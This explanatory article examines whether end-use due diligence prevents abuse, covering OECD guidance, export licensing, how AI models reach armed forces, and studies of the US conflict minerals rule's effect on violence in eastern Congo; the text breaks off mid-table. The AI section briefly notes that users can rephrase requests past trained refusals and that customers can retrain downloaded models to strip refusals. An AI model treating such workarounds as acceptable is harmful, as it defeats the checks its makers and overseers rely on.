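# Does End-Use Due Diligence Stop Companies, Including AI Providers, from Enabling Abuses?

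## What end-use due diligence asks of a company, and how to tell whether it works

End-use due diligence is the work a company does to find out what its customers or trading partners do with a product, and to act when the product contributes to abuse. The law requires some of this work, and companies do the rest by choice. It applies to products as different as tin ore, missiles, phone-hacking software and the AI models that armed forces now buy.

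It is hard to establish whether end-use due diligence stops abuse, because a company can complete every step while the abuse continues. For example, a firm that sells face-recognition cameras to a police force can screen the buyer against sanctions lists, obtain a signed promise of lawful use, train its sales staff and publish an annual report on these measures. Meanwhile, the police can use the cameras to pick out demonstrators for arrest. The firm's files could be accurate and still contain nothing about the demonstrators.

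### The terms and the duties

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy states, gives a standard definition in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (OECD, 2018). It describes due diligence as a process in which a company identifies the harms connected with its operations, supply chain and other business relationships, prevents or reduces them, and accounts for what it did. The process is ongoing because customers and conditions change. "Risk" here means risk to other people, whereas most companies use the word for risk to themselves. The guidance is voluntary, and its meaning is open to dispute. *The new OECD Due Diligence Guidance on Responsible Business Conduct*, by the campaigners Wilde-Ramsing, Justice and Quijano, broadly welcomed the guidance but found no agreement over what due diligence means.

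The OECD's 2023 update of its guidelines for multinational companies spelled out that due diligence applies both upstream, to a company's suppliers, and downstream, to its customers and users. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the new text covers those who buy, license or use a product, includes misuse the seller could foresee, and calls for measures before and at the point of sale.

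Export officials have the most exact terms for who receives a product and how it is used. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of goods with both civil and military uses, distinguishes the purchaser, who makes the deal, from the intermediate consignee, who handles the goods on the way, and the end user, who receives and ultimately uses them. A forwarding agent or other intermediary that only passes the goods along is not the end user. End use is what the product is finally used for, but a glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock defines it, on an export application, as a description of how the recipient *intends* to use the goods. Buyers may lie about that intention or change it later. Diversion occurs when a product goes to a user or use that nobody authorised. In an end-use check, an official inspects, before or after export, whether the product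 is with the stated user and serves the stated purpose.

Knowing who the customer is and knowing what the customer does with the product are separate tasks. BSR (2021), a responsible-business consultancy, drew this distinction after the military coup in Myanmar and argued that some customers are dangerous to deal with even when the product has no connection to harm.

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its part in it. The OECD separates harms that a company causes, harms to which it contributes, and harms to which its products are directly linked through somebody else's conduct. A company should stop causing or contributing to harm and help repair the damage. If it is only linked to the harm, it should use its leverage. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the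 harm. If a company has no leverage and cannot build any, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

Whether a technology seller has contributed to a harm or is only linked to it depends largely on what the seller could foresee. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that sells an AI system for monitoring workers. One buyer has a record of unlawful union-busting and uses the system to find and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to that harm, because the system's design made such use likely and the buyer's record made it even more likely. Another buyer, a university, obtains the same system for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. In this case, the seller did not substantially facilitate the harm. The general guidance counts what a company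 *should* have known as well as what it knew, which limits how far a seller can avoid responsibility by knowing little about its customers.

Laws and company policies turn this process into three kinds of duties. A disclosure duty, such as the US rule on conflict minerals, requires a company to publish what it found and did. A company can comply by truthfully describing poor practice, so any pressure to improve has to come from the investors, customers and journalists who read the report.

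A conduct duty, such as the one in the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, obliges a company to prevent or end harm, usually by making a reasonable effort. In the OECD's words, due diligence is "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", so courts and regulators have to decide how much effort was enough. The Guiding Principles warn that a company should not assume that carrying out due diligence is enough to free it from liability.

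Under a licensing duty, a company may not sell until a government gives permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2012) arranges US restrictions this way, with separate rules for nuclear, rocket, and chemical and biological weapons uses. Licensing is the strictest duty, because selling without a licence is itself the offence and prosecutors need not show that anyone was harmed. Its weakness is that officials decide before the buyer has used anything, so they have to rely on the stated end use.

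Many technology companies also write a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a product. It resembles a conduct duty, except that the company both writes and enforces the rules, and loses revenue when it enforces them.

### Measuring the effect

Most of what companies publish about due diligence describes outputs, such as reports, audits, policies and hours of training. Outcomes are changes in what happens to the people the rule should protect. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should track whether their response works and draw on feedback from those affected. One good outcome measure in *Unpacking supply chain due diligence for integrity*, a guide to bribery risks, is whether the number or size of the bribes that officials demand at a business partner's sites is falling. Counting the employees who attended an anti-bribery course would be much easier, but it wouldn't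 show whether those demands had changed.

A fall in bribes would not show that the rule worked either, because a new government might have prosecuted the officials or trade might have dwindled. Crediting the rule requires knowing what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe directly. Researchers often estimate this with a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure the change among those under a rule and subtract the change over the same period among similar people or places outside it.

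Suppose a country orders its makers of phone-hacking software to vet their police customers. Some foreign police forces buy from these makers, while others buy from makers in other countries, which the order does not cover. Researchers count unlawful searches of journalists' phones in the year before the order and the year after. All the figures are invented.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
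|---|---|---|---|
| Forces that buy from vetted makers | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Forces that buy from other makers | 60 | 50 | −10 |

Searches fell by 20 where the order applied. They also fell by 10 where it did not, perhaps because journalists had begun to use safer phones. Subtracting that general decline gives an estimated effect of 10 fewer searches, half of what a simple before-and-after count would show.

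The estimate assumes that, without the order, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can make this more believable by showing that the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but they cannot prove it. The method also gives a wrong estimate when a rule moves abuse from one group to the other, which is called displacement. The OECD gives the example of child labour, where driving children out of one industry may push them into work in another.

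In the invented case, the general decline could have been 15 in each group, with the order shifting 5 searches to forces it didn't cover. The vetted group would then fall by 20 (15 plus the 5 that moved), and the other group by 10 (15 minus those 5). The table and the estimate of 10 searches prevented would be the same, even though the order prevented none. A careful study therefore looks at where the abuse might have moved as well as where the rule applied.

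Counts of abuse are also hard to interpret, because an abuse is recorded only if somebody finds it. A company that never looks for misuse will report none, while one that hires investigators may report thirty cases in its first year and appear worse. A rise in recorded abuse after a new law can mean more abuse or more searching. The records can also make due diligence look more effective than it is. When a company cuts off an abusive customer after a newspaper exposes it, the case becomes evidence that the policy works, while customers that no newspaper investigated go unrecorded. Harm that due diligence prevented is just as hard to count, because there is rarely a public record of a sale that a cautious employee turned down in private.

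Good comparison studies are rare, particularly when the end user is an army or an intelligence service. Five questions help to judge a case that has no such study.

1. Could the company see the use? A company cannot act on what it does not know. BSR points out that many companies sell through resellers and distributors, and so lose sight of both the buyer and the use.

2. Did anyone independent check? A customer's signed assurance and a supplier's internal review both come from parties with an interest in the answer. An outside auditor, a government inspector or a court has less of one, provided that the company or customer under scrutiny does not choose the evidence.

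3. Did a bad finding have consequences? These could be a suspended contract, a fine or a refused licence. The OECD treats ending a relationship as a last resort, and the Guiding Principles say that the more severe the abuse, the sooner a company should see change before deciding whether to leave. If no customer ever loses anything, the threat has little force.

4. Could the customer go elsewhere? A seller with many rivals may protect its own conscience by leaving and change nothing for the victims. The OECD observes that developers of general-purpose AI and makers of advanced chips are so few that their customers may find them difficult or impossible to replace, which ought to give these suppliers unusual leverage. Against that, a state has means of pressing a supplier that an ordinary customer lacks, including the power to change the law.

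5. Did anything change for the people harmed? This is the question that matters most, and the one for which evidence is scarcest. A regime can do well on the other four and still fail here, for instance if the abusers switch to a different tool.

### How AI models reach an armed force

How much an AI supplier can see of the end use depends heavily on how the model is delivered. The product itself reveals little. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, list the operational work in which armed forces use AI: command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapon systems, and cyber and information operations. Armed forces also use it for logistics, health services and personnel management. The same general-purpose language model can summarise maintenance records and intercepted phone calls, so a supplier that knows only that an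 army has bought access does not know the end use.

The table describes the usual routes from the model maker's point of view. A particular contract can give the maker more or less than the table shows.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the maker can typically see | What the maker can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own public service | The maker | The account, the requests and the answers | One account, one feature or the whole service |
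| A commercial cloud | Usually the cloud company | Whatever its contract with the cloud company provides | Further supply through that cloud; the cloud company controls the account |
| A classified government network | The government or its cloud supplier | Little or nothing, unless the contract gives the maker a role | Future updates, and any safeguards it still operates |
| A contractor's platform | The contractor, or a cloud company working for it | The contractor, but often not the final user | The contractor's access, and with it that of all the contractor's customers |
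| Model files | The customer | Nothing | Nothing already delivered; only new versions and support |

On its own service, an AI maker can use all the tools the OECD lists: identity checks on customers, limits on how much a user can generate, filters on unsafe requests, bans on particular uses and suspension of the system. But it still has to infer the purpose of a request from its words. A request to translate a list of names and addresses looks the same whether the list is for delivering aid or for making arrests.

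When an army runs an AI model on a rented commercial cloud, the cloud company and the model's maker each know only part of what the army is doing. The cloud company knows the account and how much storage and computing the army buys, but it may have promised not to look at the content. The model's maker may know even less. Each can plausibly say the other was better placed to notice misuse.

Two companies' accounts of their work with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) suggest that what an AI maker can see on a classified network, which is separate from the public internet, depends on the contract at least as much as on the secrecy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is inside the Pentagon's classified networks, according to an Associated Press report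 in Newsday (2026). A company declaration quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) says that Anthropic staff cannot log in to the military's systems or read what users type, and can supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. OpenAI describes a Pentagon contract under which its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The two accounts differ sharply but are compatible. Both companies had something to prove, since Anthropic was answering the charge that it might interfere with military operations and OpenAI was defending a deal that its rival had not reached.

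A model can be trained to refuse certain requests, and this control remains even when the maker has no access to the model. Filters around the model can also refuse requests, but somebody has to operate them. Trained refusal is a crude safeguard, because the user can rephrase the request and the maker doesn't learn of refusals inside a closed network.

Contractors add another layer between an AI company and the end user. Goussac and Boulanin note that AI is usually a component, which an armed force may acquire inside a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one or as separate software. The model's maker is then like a parts manufacturer whose customer has customers of its own. Its main sanction is to cut off the contractor, but that may also cut off a hospital or a relief agency that uses the contractor's product.

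A company that releases downloadable model files gives up nearly all control over their use. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the OECD concedes that such terms may be difficult to enforce when anyone can download the full system, and a capable customer can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The company's remaining leverage comes from updates and support, which can matter for military systems. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that military AI keeps changing after purchase, through updates, retraining and new data, so a single legal review before use is not enough. When an army returns to its supplier for the next version, the supplier can ask how it used the last one.

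## Conflict minerals: the US disclosure rule and violence in eastern Congo

The US rule on conflict minerals is one of the few due diligence rules whose effect on violence researchers have measured using a comparison group. It requires manufacturers to ask where their metals came from, which can be mines in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo ("Congo" below), where armed groups tax miners, rob civilians, and fight the army and each other. Most of the studies found that violence around gold mines rose after Congress passed the law. The findings for tin, tantalum and tungsten mines are mixed, and it is uncertain how much of the change the law caused.

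### What the rule requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of July 2010, covers four metals: tantalum, used in capacitors for phones and computers; tin, used in solder; tungsten, used in drill bits and cutting tools; and gold, used in jewellery and electronics. Researchers call the first three the 3Ts. Congress expected armed groups to come under pressure to stop fighting if they earned less from these metals, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

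The Act left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and companies had to file their first reports by the end of May 2014. The rule applies to US and foreign companies that report to the SEC if they make products, or have them made, and those products need one of the four metals to work or to be produced.

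Such a company begins with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether its metals came from Congo or one of the nine countries bordering it, or from scrap. The SEC prescribed no method, but the inquiry has to be reasonably designed and carried out in good faith. If the company has no reason to think that the metals came from those countries, it reports this and doesn't have to investigate further.

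Otherwise the company must carry out due diligence on the source of the metals and everyone who handled them, and try to find out whether the trade benefited armed groups. It follows a recognised framework, nearly always the OECD's five-step guidance on minerals. It then describes its work in a longer conflict minerals report, and repeats the process every year.

The US rule only requires disclosure, so a company may keep buying from a mine that an armed group controls. It can be liable if it fails to comply in good faith, but the main pressure on it is bad publicity.

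The courts weakened that pressure. The original rule required companies to state on their websites which products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. This guidance does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the full rule. As of June 2024 a review of the rule was on the SEC's long-term agenda, so the commissioners were unlikely to act within a year.

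### What companies found out

The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials suggested that mergers and companies leaving the stock market may have caused the decline. People in the industry told GAO that some companies may also have concluded that the SEC would not punish them for failing to file.

GAO read a random sample of 100 filings from 2023, so its estimates for all filers are accurate to within about 10 percentage points. After their first inquiry, 63% of companies had a preliminary answer about origin: 47% thought some of their metals might come from Congo or its neighbours, 15% thought none did, and 1% used only scrap. About a third could not determine the origin.

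Nearly all filers (94%) went on to due diligence, including many that already had a preliminary answer. Of the filers that did due diligence, 62% could not determine afterward whether their metals came from the region, which is about 58% of all filers.

Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence could say whether their metals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the metals had not. None of the 100 companies called its products "conflict free," which would have required it to hire an auditor. Seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit, so almost all the companies that reported no such financing had assessed themselves.

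Much of this ignorance comes from long supply chains. GAO heard that a single company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and that some electronic components go back and forth between the same two or three factories before moving on. About 95% of companies sent questionnaires to their suppliers. Some suppliers did not answer, and others described all their products, including parts the customer had never bought. An estimated 43% of companies reported incomplete or inaccurate replies.

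### Smelter audits and tagged bags

Manufacturers can rarely trace a metal to the mine, so industry programmes concentrate on the smelters and refiners that process the ore. There are relatively few of them worldwide. They are also the last place where anyone can establish the ore's origin, because melting destroys its geological traces (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024, *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*).

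The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the largest programme. Independent assessors examine how a smelter buys its ore, and the initiative publishes a list of the smelters that pass. A manufacturer can compare this list with the smelters its suppliers name. About 79% of the 2023 filers used information from such a programme.

A company that buys only from approved smelters may still not know which country its tin came from. Smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, and some audit programmes publish one combined list of countries for all their smelters. The 62% of companies that could not determine an origin therefore include some that had taken real precautions. Some smelters have left the programmes, arguing that many of their customers are not subject to the US rule.

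Manufacturers increasingly reported using approved smelters. Baik and colleagues collected the smelter lists that companies filed from 2014 to 2018. Among companies that disclosed enough to calculate it, the average share of approved smelters rose from 45% to 82%. After a smelter gained approval, about 23 more companies named it as a supplier than expected, given lasting differences between smelters and changes in the countries where they operate. Companies whose filings attracted more downloads went on to report a slightly higher share of approved smelters, by 1.2 percentage points for every 100 downloads. The average filing had 84 downloads a year.

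These figures are evidence that the rule changed what companies reported, and probably what some of them bought, although they do not measure purchases directly. The average company in the data listed 170 smelters, and fewer than half named any. The number of companies naming *unapproved* smelters also grew over the period, which suggests that part of the increase came from more complete lists.

An approved smelter still has to know where its ore came from, and for the 3Ts this often depends on tagging. Officials or inspectors first check that a mine is free of armed groups and child labour. Workers then put the ore in bags with numbered tags, and the tags and paperwork go with it to the exporter and the smelter. The tin industry's ITSCI programme is the main scheme of this kind in the region. Such schemes also collect incident reports. One organisation that runs tracing in Congo, Rwanda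 and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 as highly serious. In one incident, an armed group fired shots around a mine, burned a mining policeman's house and kidnapped his wife and children.

The reliability of a tag depends on inspection at the mine. Under the regional certification system, inspectors must recertify an approved mine every year, or every three years if an exporter's own risk assessment supports the approval. But many sites are remote and dangerous, and a Congolese official told GAO that inspectors had visited only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. Smugglers can also put genuine tags on ore from elsewhere. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness, which had lobbied for Section 1502, reported that ITSCI had allowed this to happen in North and South Kivu, the two provinces at the centre of the trade.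 According to GAO's summary, the ore came from unapproved mines, some controlled by armed groups.

### The boycott of 2010 and 2011

The law had its largest economic effect years before any company filed a report. In September 2010 Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned all artisanal mining (mining by hand, with little machinery) in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. The ban lasted until March 2011. By then two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia, had announced that they would stop buying from smelters that could not prove their ore had no links to the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying in Congo.

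Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, explain that many buyers left Congo because documenting a whole supply chain was costly and uncertain, while avoiding the country was easy. Congo produced about 15% of the world's coltan, the ore of tantalum, and only a tiny fraction of its tin, tungsten and gold. A company could therefore satisfy its customers by buying elsewhere, without improving conditions at any Congolese mine. The OECD treats leaving as a last resort, but companies often did it first because it was the least expensive option.

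Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts) fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain some of the drop, but satellite images also showed forest clearance slowing around 3T mines and not around gold mines. Some Chinese buyers, who were not subject to the law, kept buying at a large discount. Up to 16% of Congo's population depended on artisanal mining. GAO reports that a study by Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found the number of workers at surveyed 3T mines fell by 42% to 51%.

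### Counting the violence

Most of the research on violence follows a design by Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017). They divided eastern Congo into territories, each about as large as a US county, and compared those that the law was likely to affect most (the "treated" territories) with the rest, before and after July 2010. The treated territories were the 22 in the three provinces where Kabila banned mining, plus five others on a US government map of conflict mining zones. They took data on battles and attacks from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which compiles news stories and reports from local organisations, and the locations of mines from the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute that sends survey teams to the mines.

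Using data up to 2012, Parker and Vadheim found more looting of civilians in the treated territories, and more battles where there was gold. They argue that an armed group that expects to hold a tin mine for years has some reason to tax the miners moderately and keep rivals away, because miners who flee or starve pay nothing. When the buyers disappeared, taxing the miners no longer brought in money, so the group could turn to robbing nearby villages or fighting for a gold mine.

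Stoop and colleagues repeated this work with 2,282 mines in place of 659, and with data up to 2015. They looked at whether each of 70 territories had at least one battle, one looting or one attack on civilians in each month. Before the law, a treated territory had a battle in 12.7% of months on average. After it, every ten gold mines in a treated territory added 1.2 percentage points to that figure. The average treated territory had 46.8 gold mines, so the calculation is:

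4.68 × 1.2 ≈ 5.6 percentage points, and 5.6 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 44%.

In a territory with the average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more likely, looting 51% more likely, and violence against civilians 28% more likely. In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, battles and looting both became more than twice as likely. In territories without gold mines, there was no significant increase in any of the three over this longer period.

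Bloem followed events to 2016 and compared Congo and its neighbours with other African countries. According to GAO, the study found that the Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) has the longest data series, covering 90 territories and cities from July 2004 to December 2022. In treated areas with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely (with a statistical uncertainty range of 43% to 95%) and battles 102% more likely. Before the law, treated areas with gold mines had a violent event in about 14% of months, so a 69% increase adds roughly ten months with a violent event in every hundred. The paper found no overall reduction in violence and no reliable effect of the number of 3T mines.

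This is the same analysis that appears in GAO's report. The main results tables contain the same figures, and at least one of the authors worked at GAO, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Rockmore and colleagues write that violence became more likely in treated areas with the fewest and the most 3T mines, but the estimates in their own table are negative, which would mean it became less likely. GAO's report contains both versions, so this result is unusable.

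Baik and colleagues report the most favourable findings for the law. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and examined conflict from 2010 to 2019. They measured how conflict in mining areas changed after 2014 relative to areas without mines, then compared that change between the ten countries the rule covers and the rest of the continent. Mining areas in the covered countries had about 35% fewer conflicts than if they had followed the pattern elsewhere.

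The paper qualifies this result in a footnote, which says that conflict in those mining areas may have stayed roughly level while it rose in mining areas elsewhere in Africa. The paper's separate analysis of eastern Congo found a significant fall in conflict after 2014 in territories with many 3T mines and "weak evidence" of a rise in territories with many gold mines.

| Study | Area and last year of data | When the "after" period starts | Main result |
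|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Eastern Congo, 2012 | July 2010 | More looting, and more battles where there was gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | Eastern Congo, 2015 | July 2010 | Battles 44% likelier with an average number of gold mines |
| Bloem | Congo and its neighbours, 2016 | 2010 | Probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled |
| Baik and colleagues | Africa, and eastern Congo separately, 2019 | After 2014 | Less conflict around 3T mines; weak evidence of more around gold |
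| Rockmore and colleagues (same analysis as GAO) | Eastern Congo, 2022 | July 2010 | Violent events 69% likelier with an average number of gold mines; no overall reduction |

The five studies' agreement on gold is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they share data and methods. All five take their conflict data from ACLED, and those that look at gold in eastern Congo rely on the IPIS mine surveys. Most also divide the territories as Parker and Vadheim did, so a flaw in that division would affect every study that uses it.

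### Why the studies disagree

The choice of starting date matters most. Baik and colleagues measure the law's effect from after 2014 because companies had barely begun to trace their metals before then. In the first year of filing, most could not say whether their products contained metals from the region, and the US government did not publish a full list of smelters until 2014. Rockmore and colleagues reply that everyone had already reacted by then. Kabila's ban and the electronics boycott came in 2010 and 2011, so they argue that 2010 to 2014 cannot be treated as a period without the law. In their data, treated and untreated areas start to diverge after July 2010, with no visible change in 2014.

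An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose a tin-mining territory had violence in 10% of months before 2010, in 16% during the boycott, and in 12% after 2014, when approved smelters had started to buy again, while violence in the comparison territories stayed constant. A study that compares the periods before and after 2010 would find that the law increased violence. A study that compares the years after 2014 with the four years before would find that violence fell by a quarter. The second result would help an official decide whether to keep the filing requirement now that the boycott is over, but it could not show that the law had left Congo better off.

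The earlier start date, 2010, is better for judging whether the law reduced violence, because companies and governments acted in response to the law before any disclosures were due. In its comments on GAO's draft, the SEC objected that GAO was attributing effects of the Act to the disclosure rule. GAO answered that it had to start in 2010 to capture everything done in anticipation of the rule.

Kabila's ban is a harder problem. It covered 22 of the 27 treated territories, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate its effects from those of the US law. Kabila said that the ban was a response to conflict minerals, which would make it partly a consequence of the US law. Some scholars think that the government mainly wanted to remove unregistered miners from land it had granted to industrial companies. If so, it might have imposed the ban without the US law, and the studies' estimates would include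 some harm that the law did not cause. However, the ban lasted only six months, and the increase around gold mines was still visible years later, so the ban could explain that increase only if it set off a lasting change.

The treated territories also differ from the others in ways unrelated to metals. They include all of North Kivu, whose capital the rebel group M23 captured in 2012. M23 began a new rebellion in November 2021, with Rwandan support, according to United Nations investigators. The studies control for events that affected all of eastern Congo equally, such as elections, but a rebellion in one province would look like an effect of the law. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate for the treated territories as a whole. The gold result is somewhat more reliable, because M23 could have produced it only by increasing violence more in treated territories with many gold mines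 than in those with few.

Better record-keeping might have exaggerated the increase in violence. In 2017 several organisations founded the Kivu Security Tracker, which recorded attacks in the east more thoroughly than anyone had before. Events that only the tracker reported made up 6% of ACLED's violent events there in 2017 and 38% in 2018. Rockmore and colleagues removed these events and found nearly the same effect of gold mines. Their main measure was also whether a month had any violence, which better reporting affects less than a count of events. Stoop and colleagues had found the increase around gold mines in data that ended before the tracker existed. Better reporting is even less likely to explain the fall in violence that Baik and colleagues found around 3T mines, since it would normally raise the recorded figures.

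The studies also used different mines. Parker and Vadheim's data covered the 659 mines that survey teams had reached by 2010, which probably favoured mines near roads and away from fighting. Later surveys added many sites that had been too remote or dangerous to visit, but violence after 2010 may have influenced which mines the teams reached or which ones opened. When Rockmore and colleagues kept only the mines visited before 2011, the effect of each gold mine was larger.

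The Africa-wide part of Baik and colleagues' study relies on large industrial mines, and their data often don't identify the metal a mine produces. Industrial companies protect their sites with guards, and sometimes with soldiers and police. A conflict minerals expert told GAO that armed groups had left the area around two Congolese mines when the mines became industrial. A fall in conflict around industrial mines is therefore weak evidence about conflict at sites where people dig by hand, which are the sites armed groups mostly prey on.

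Overall, there is no sign that the law reduced violence in eastern Congo compared with the years before 2010, and there is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that it increased violence around gold mines. The evidence for an improvement around 3T mines after 2014 comes mainly from one study. GAO also examined eight neighbouring countries and found that the rule had probably not affected violence there.

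### From tin to gold

The rise in violence around gold is an example of displacement. Section 1502 covers gold as well as tin, tantalum and tungsten, but it constrained the gold trade much less.

Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where buyers do not report to the SEC. Gold is also far easier to hide than tin, tantalum and tungsten ores, which are bulky and come mixed with waste rock that can help to identify where they were mined. A small amount of gold is worth a great deal, miners can easily separate it from the rock, and once melted it looks like gold from anywhere else. Taxes also encourage smuggling. The campaign group IMPACT estimated in 2021 that exporting hand-mined gold legally cost 12% of its value from one Congolese province and 19% from another. United Nations investigators reported in 2019 that smugglers took most of this gold through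 neighbouring countries, usually on its way to Dubai.

An armed group that lost its income from tin could therefore replace it by taking over a gold mine, if it could drive out whoever was there. This would explain why battles increased around gold mines in particular. Bloem also proposes that unemployment contributed, because miners who had lost their jobs had more reason to join armed groups. On its own, that should have increased violence around the 3T mines where the jobs disappeared, but the studies covering longer periods do not find this. Unemployment may have worsened the violence in the first years, when looting rose across the treated territories, without determining where the fighting was later concentrated.

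The increase around gold mines remained after Stoop and colleagues and Rockmore and colleagues controlled for metal prices. Both teams included the world price of each metal, multiplied by the number of mines producing it in each territory. The price of gold more than tripled between 2004 and 2015, which would be a simpler explanation for the increase because it could have drawn armed groups to gold mines without any American law.

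Rockmore and colleagues think their estimates understate the harm, because some of the violence may have moved to untreated territories, which serve as the comparison group.

### Armed groups at the mines

Armed groups seem to have become weaker at many 3T mines, a narrower success that supporters of the law can point to. A 2017 US State Department cable reported that reforms prompted by tracing schemes had reduced the groups' presence, and crime in general, around these mines. United Nations investigators also found that the groups had fewer opportunities to profit from the 3Ts as tracing spread to more sites. Neither source found a similar improvement for gold.

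Surveys of the mines are consistent with this account but don't prove it. IPIS teams visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between January 2021 and April 2023, and found that armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 35% of the 3T mines and 55% of the gold mines. Tagging could explain the gap, but so could the attraction of gold, and a single survey is not enough to establish which. Interference at 35% of 3T mines is still high after more than a decade of due diligence.

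A 2020 study by the Project on Resources and Governance and others compared mining communities with and without tracing schemes. Households in communities with a scheme reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and saw government mining officials more often, but they did not report feeling safer. This suggests that control of a mine can improve while life around it remains dangerous.

The supporters' argument also assumes that armed groups depend on minerals. United Nations investigators estimated that fees at a mine with at least 100 diggers brought an armed group at least $15,000 to $20,000 a month. By their count, M23 earned about $27,000 a month by taxing people carrying goods through one border crossing into Uganda. Armed groups also tax crops, set up roadblocks, kidnap people for ransom, and sell timber and charcoal. Experts told GAO that metals help sustain the conflict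 but are not its main cause, and that they would not have expected a disclosure rule alone to reduce it much. This is a fair defence of the companies that complied, but it also means that the law was unlikely to achieve what Congress wanted even if every company had traced all its minerals.

The gains at the 3T mines have also proved fragile. In December 2023 United Nations investigators reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups were interfering widely in the mining of all three metals. Six months later they found that M23 and other groups still controlled the trade there, and that some of the ore was going to Rwanda. Rwanda's recorded exports of tantalum rose 50% in 2023. In May 2024 an industry association warned the smelters in its audit programme that ore from Congo and Rwanda might be financing armed groups, and reminded them that under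 the guidelines they should disengage where there was a reasonable risk of this.

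## OECD guidance and the laws built on it

The OECD wrote the due diligence process that most companies follow under the US minerals rule, and European lawmakers later based binding laws on its work. The OECD's own standards cover how customers use a product, but they are voluntary and seldom lead to a remedy for victims. The European laws mostly stop applying once the product reaches the customer.

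### The six steps

The OECD divides due diligence into six steps, which a hypothetical sale can illustrate. A company makes AI software that turns recorded phone calls into searchable text, and a reseller wants to supply it to a police force in a country that jails journalists.

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management. The company puts a senior manager in charge, ties part of the sales team's pay to following the policy, and writes the same terms into the reseller's contract.

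2. Identify and assess harms. A short questionnaire, which staff complete for every sale, flags this one because of the buyer and the country. Staff then consult press freedom groups and court records. They rank each risk by its likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Few journalists may be at risk, but nobody can give them back years in prison, so the risk ranks high.

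3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harms. The company can refuse the sale. It can also remove the feature that searches for a named speaker, and reserve the right to withhold updates if the police misuse the product.

4. Track the results. The company asks defence lawyers whether transcripts from its software have turned up in trials of journalists.

5. Communicate. It publishes the risks it found, what it did about them and whether that worked.

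6. Provide remedy, or help to provide it. If a court jails a journalist on the strength of a transcript and the company contributed to this, it should help to put the harm right, for instance by paying compensation.

The sixth step, providing a remedy, applies in full only to a company that caused or contributed to the harm. A chatbot maker causes harm, for example, when it lets its model leak users' private data. A company that is only linked to the harm through a business partner should press that partner to provide the remedy.

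A company's category can change. In one of the OECD's examples, the developer of a system for detecting skin cancer buys labelled images from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. At first the developer is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to it. By the same reasoning, the company in the invented sale might be only linked to the first arrest. If it kept sending updates after newspapers had reported how the police were using them, it would find it hard to argue that it was still only linked to the harm.

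At every step, the company judges its own work. Outsiders who disagree can turn to the OECD's complaint system.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

Each government that adheres to the OECD's guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about companies operating in or from its country. There are 52 of them. Anyone can complain about harm anywhere in the world. The contact point first decides whether to accept the complaint, then offers to mediate. Afterwards it publishes a final statement, usually with recommendations, and some contact points also rule on whether the company breached the guidelines. No contact point can fine a company or order it to compensate anyone.

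Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). They closed 56 complaints that year:

| Outcome in 2025 | Complaints |
|---|---|
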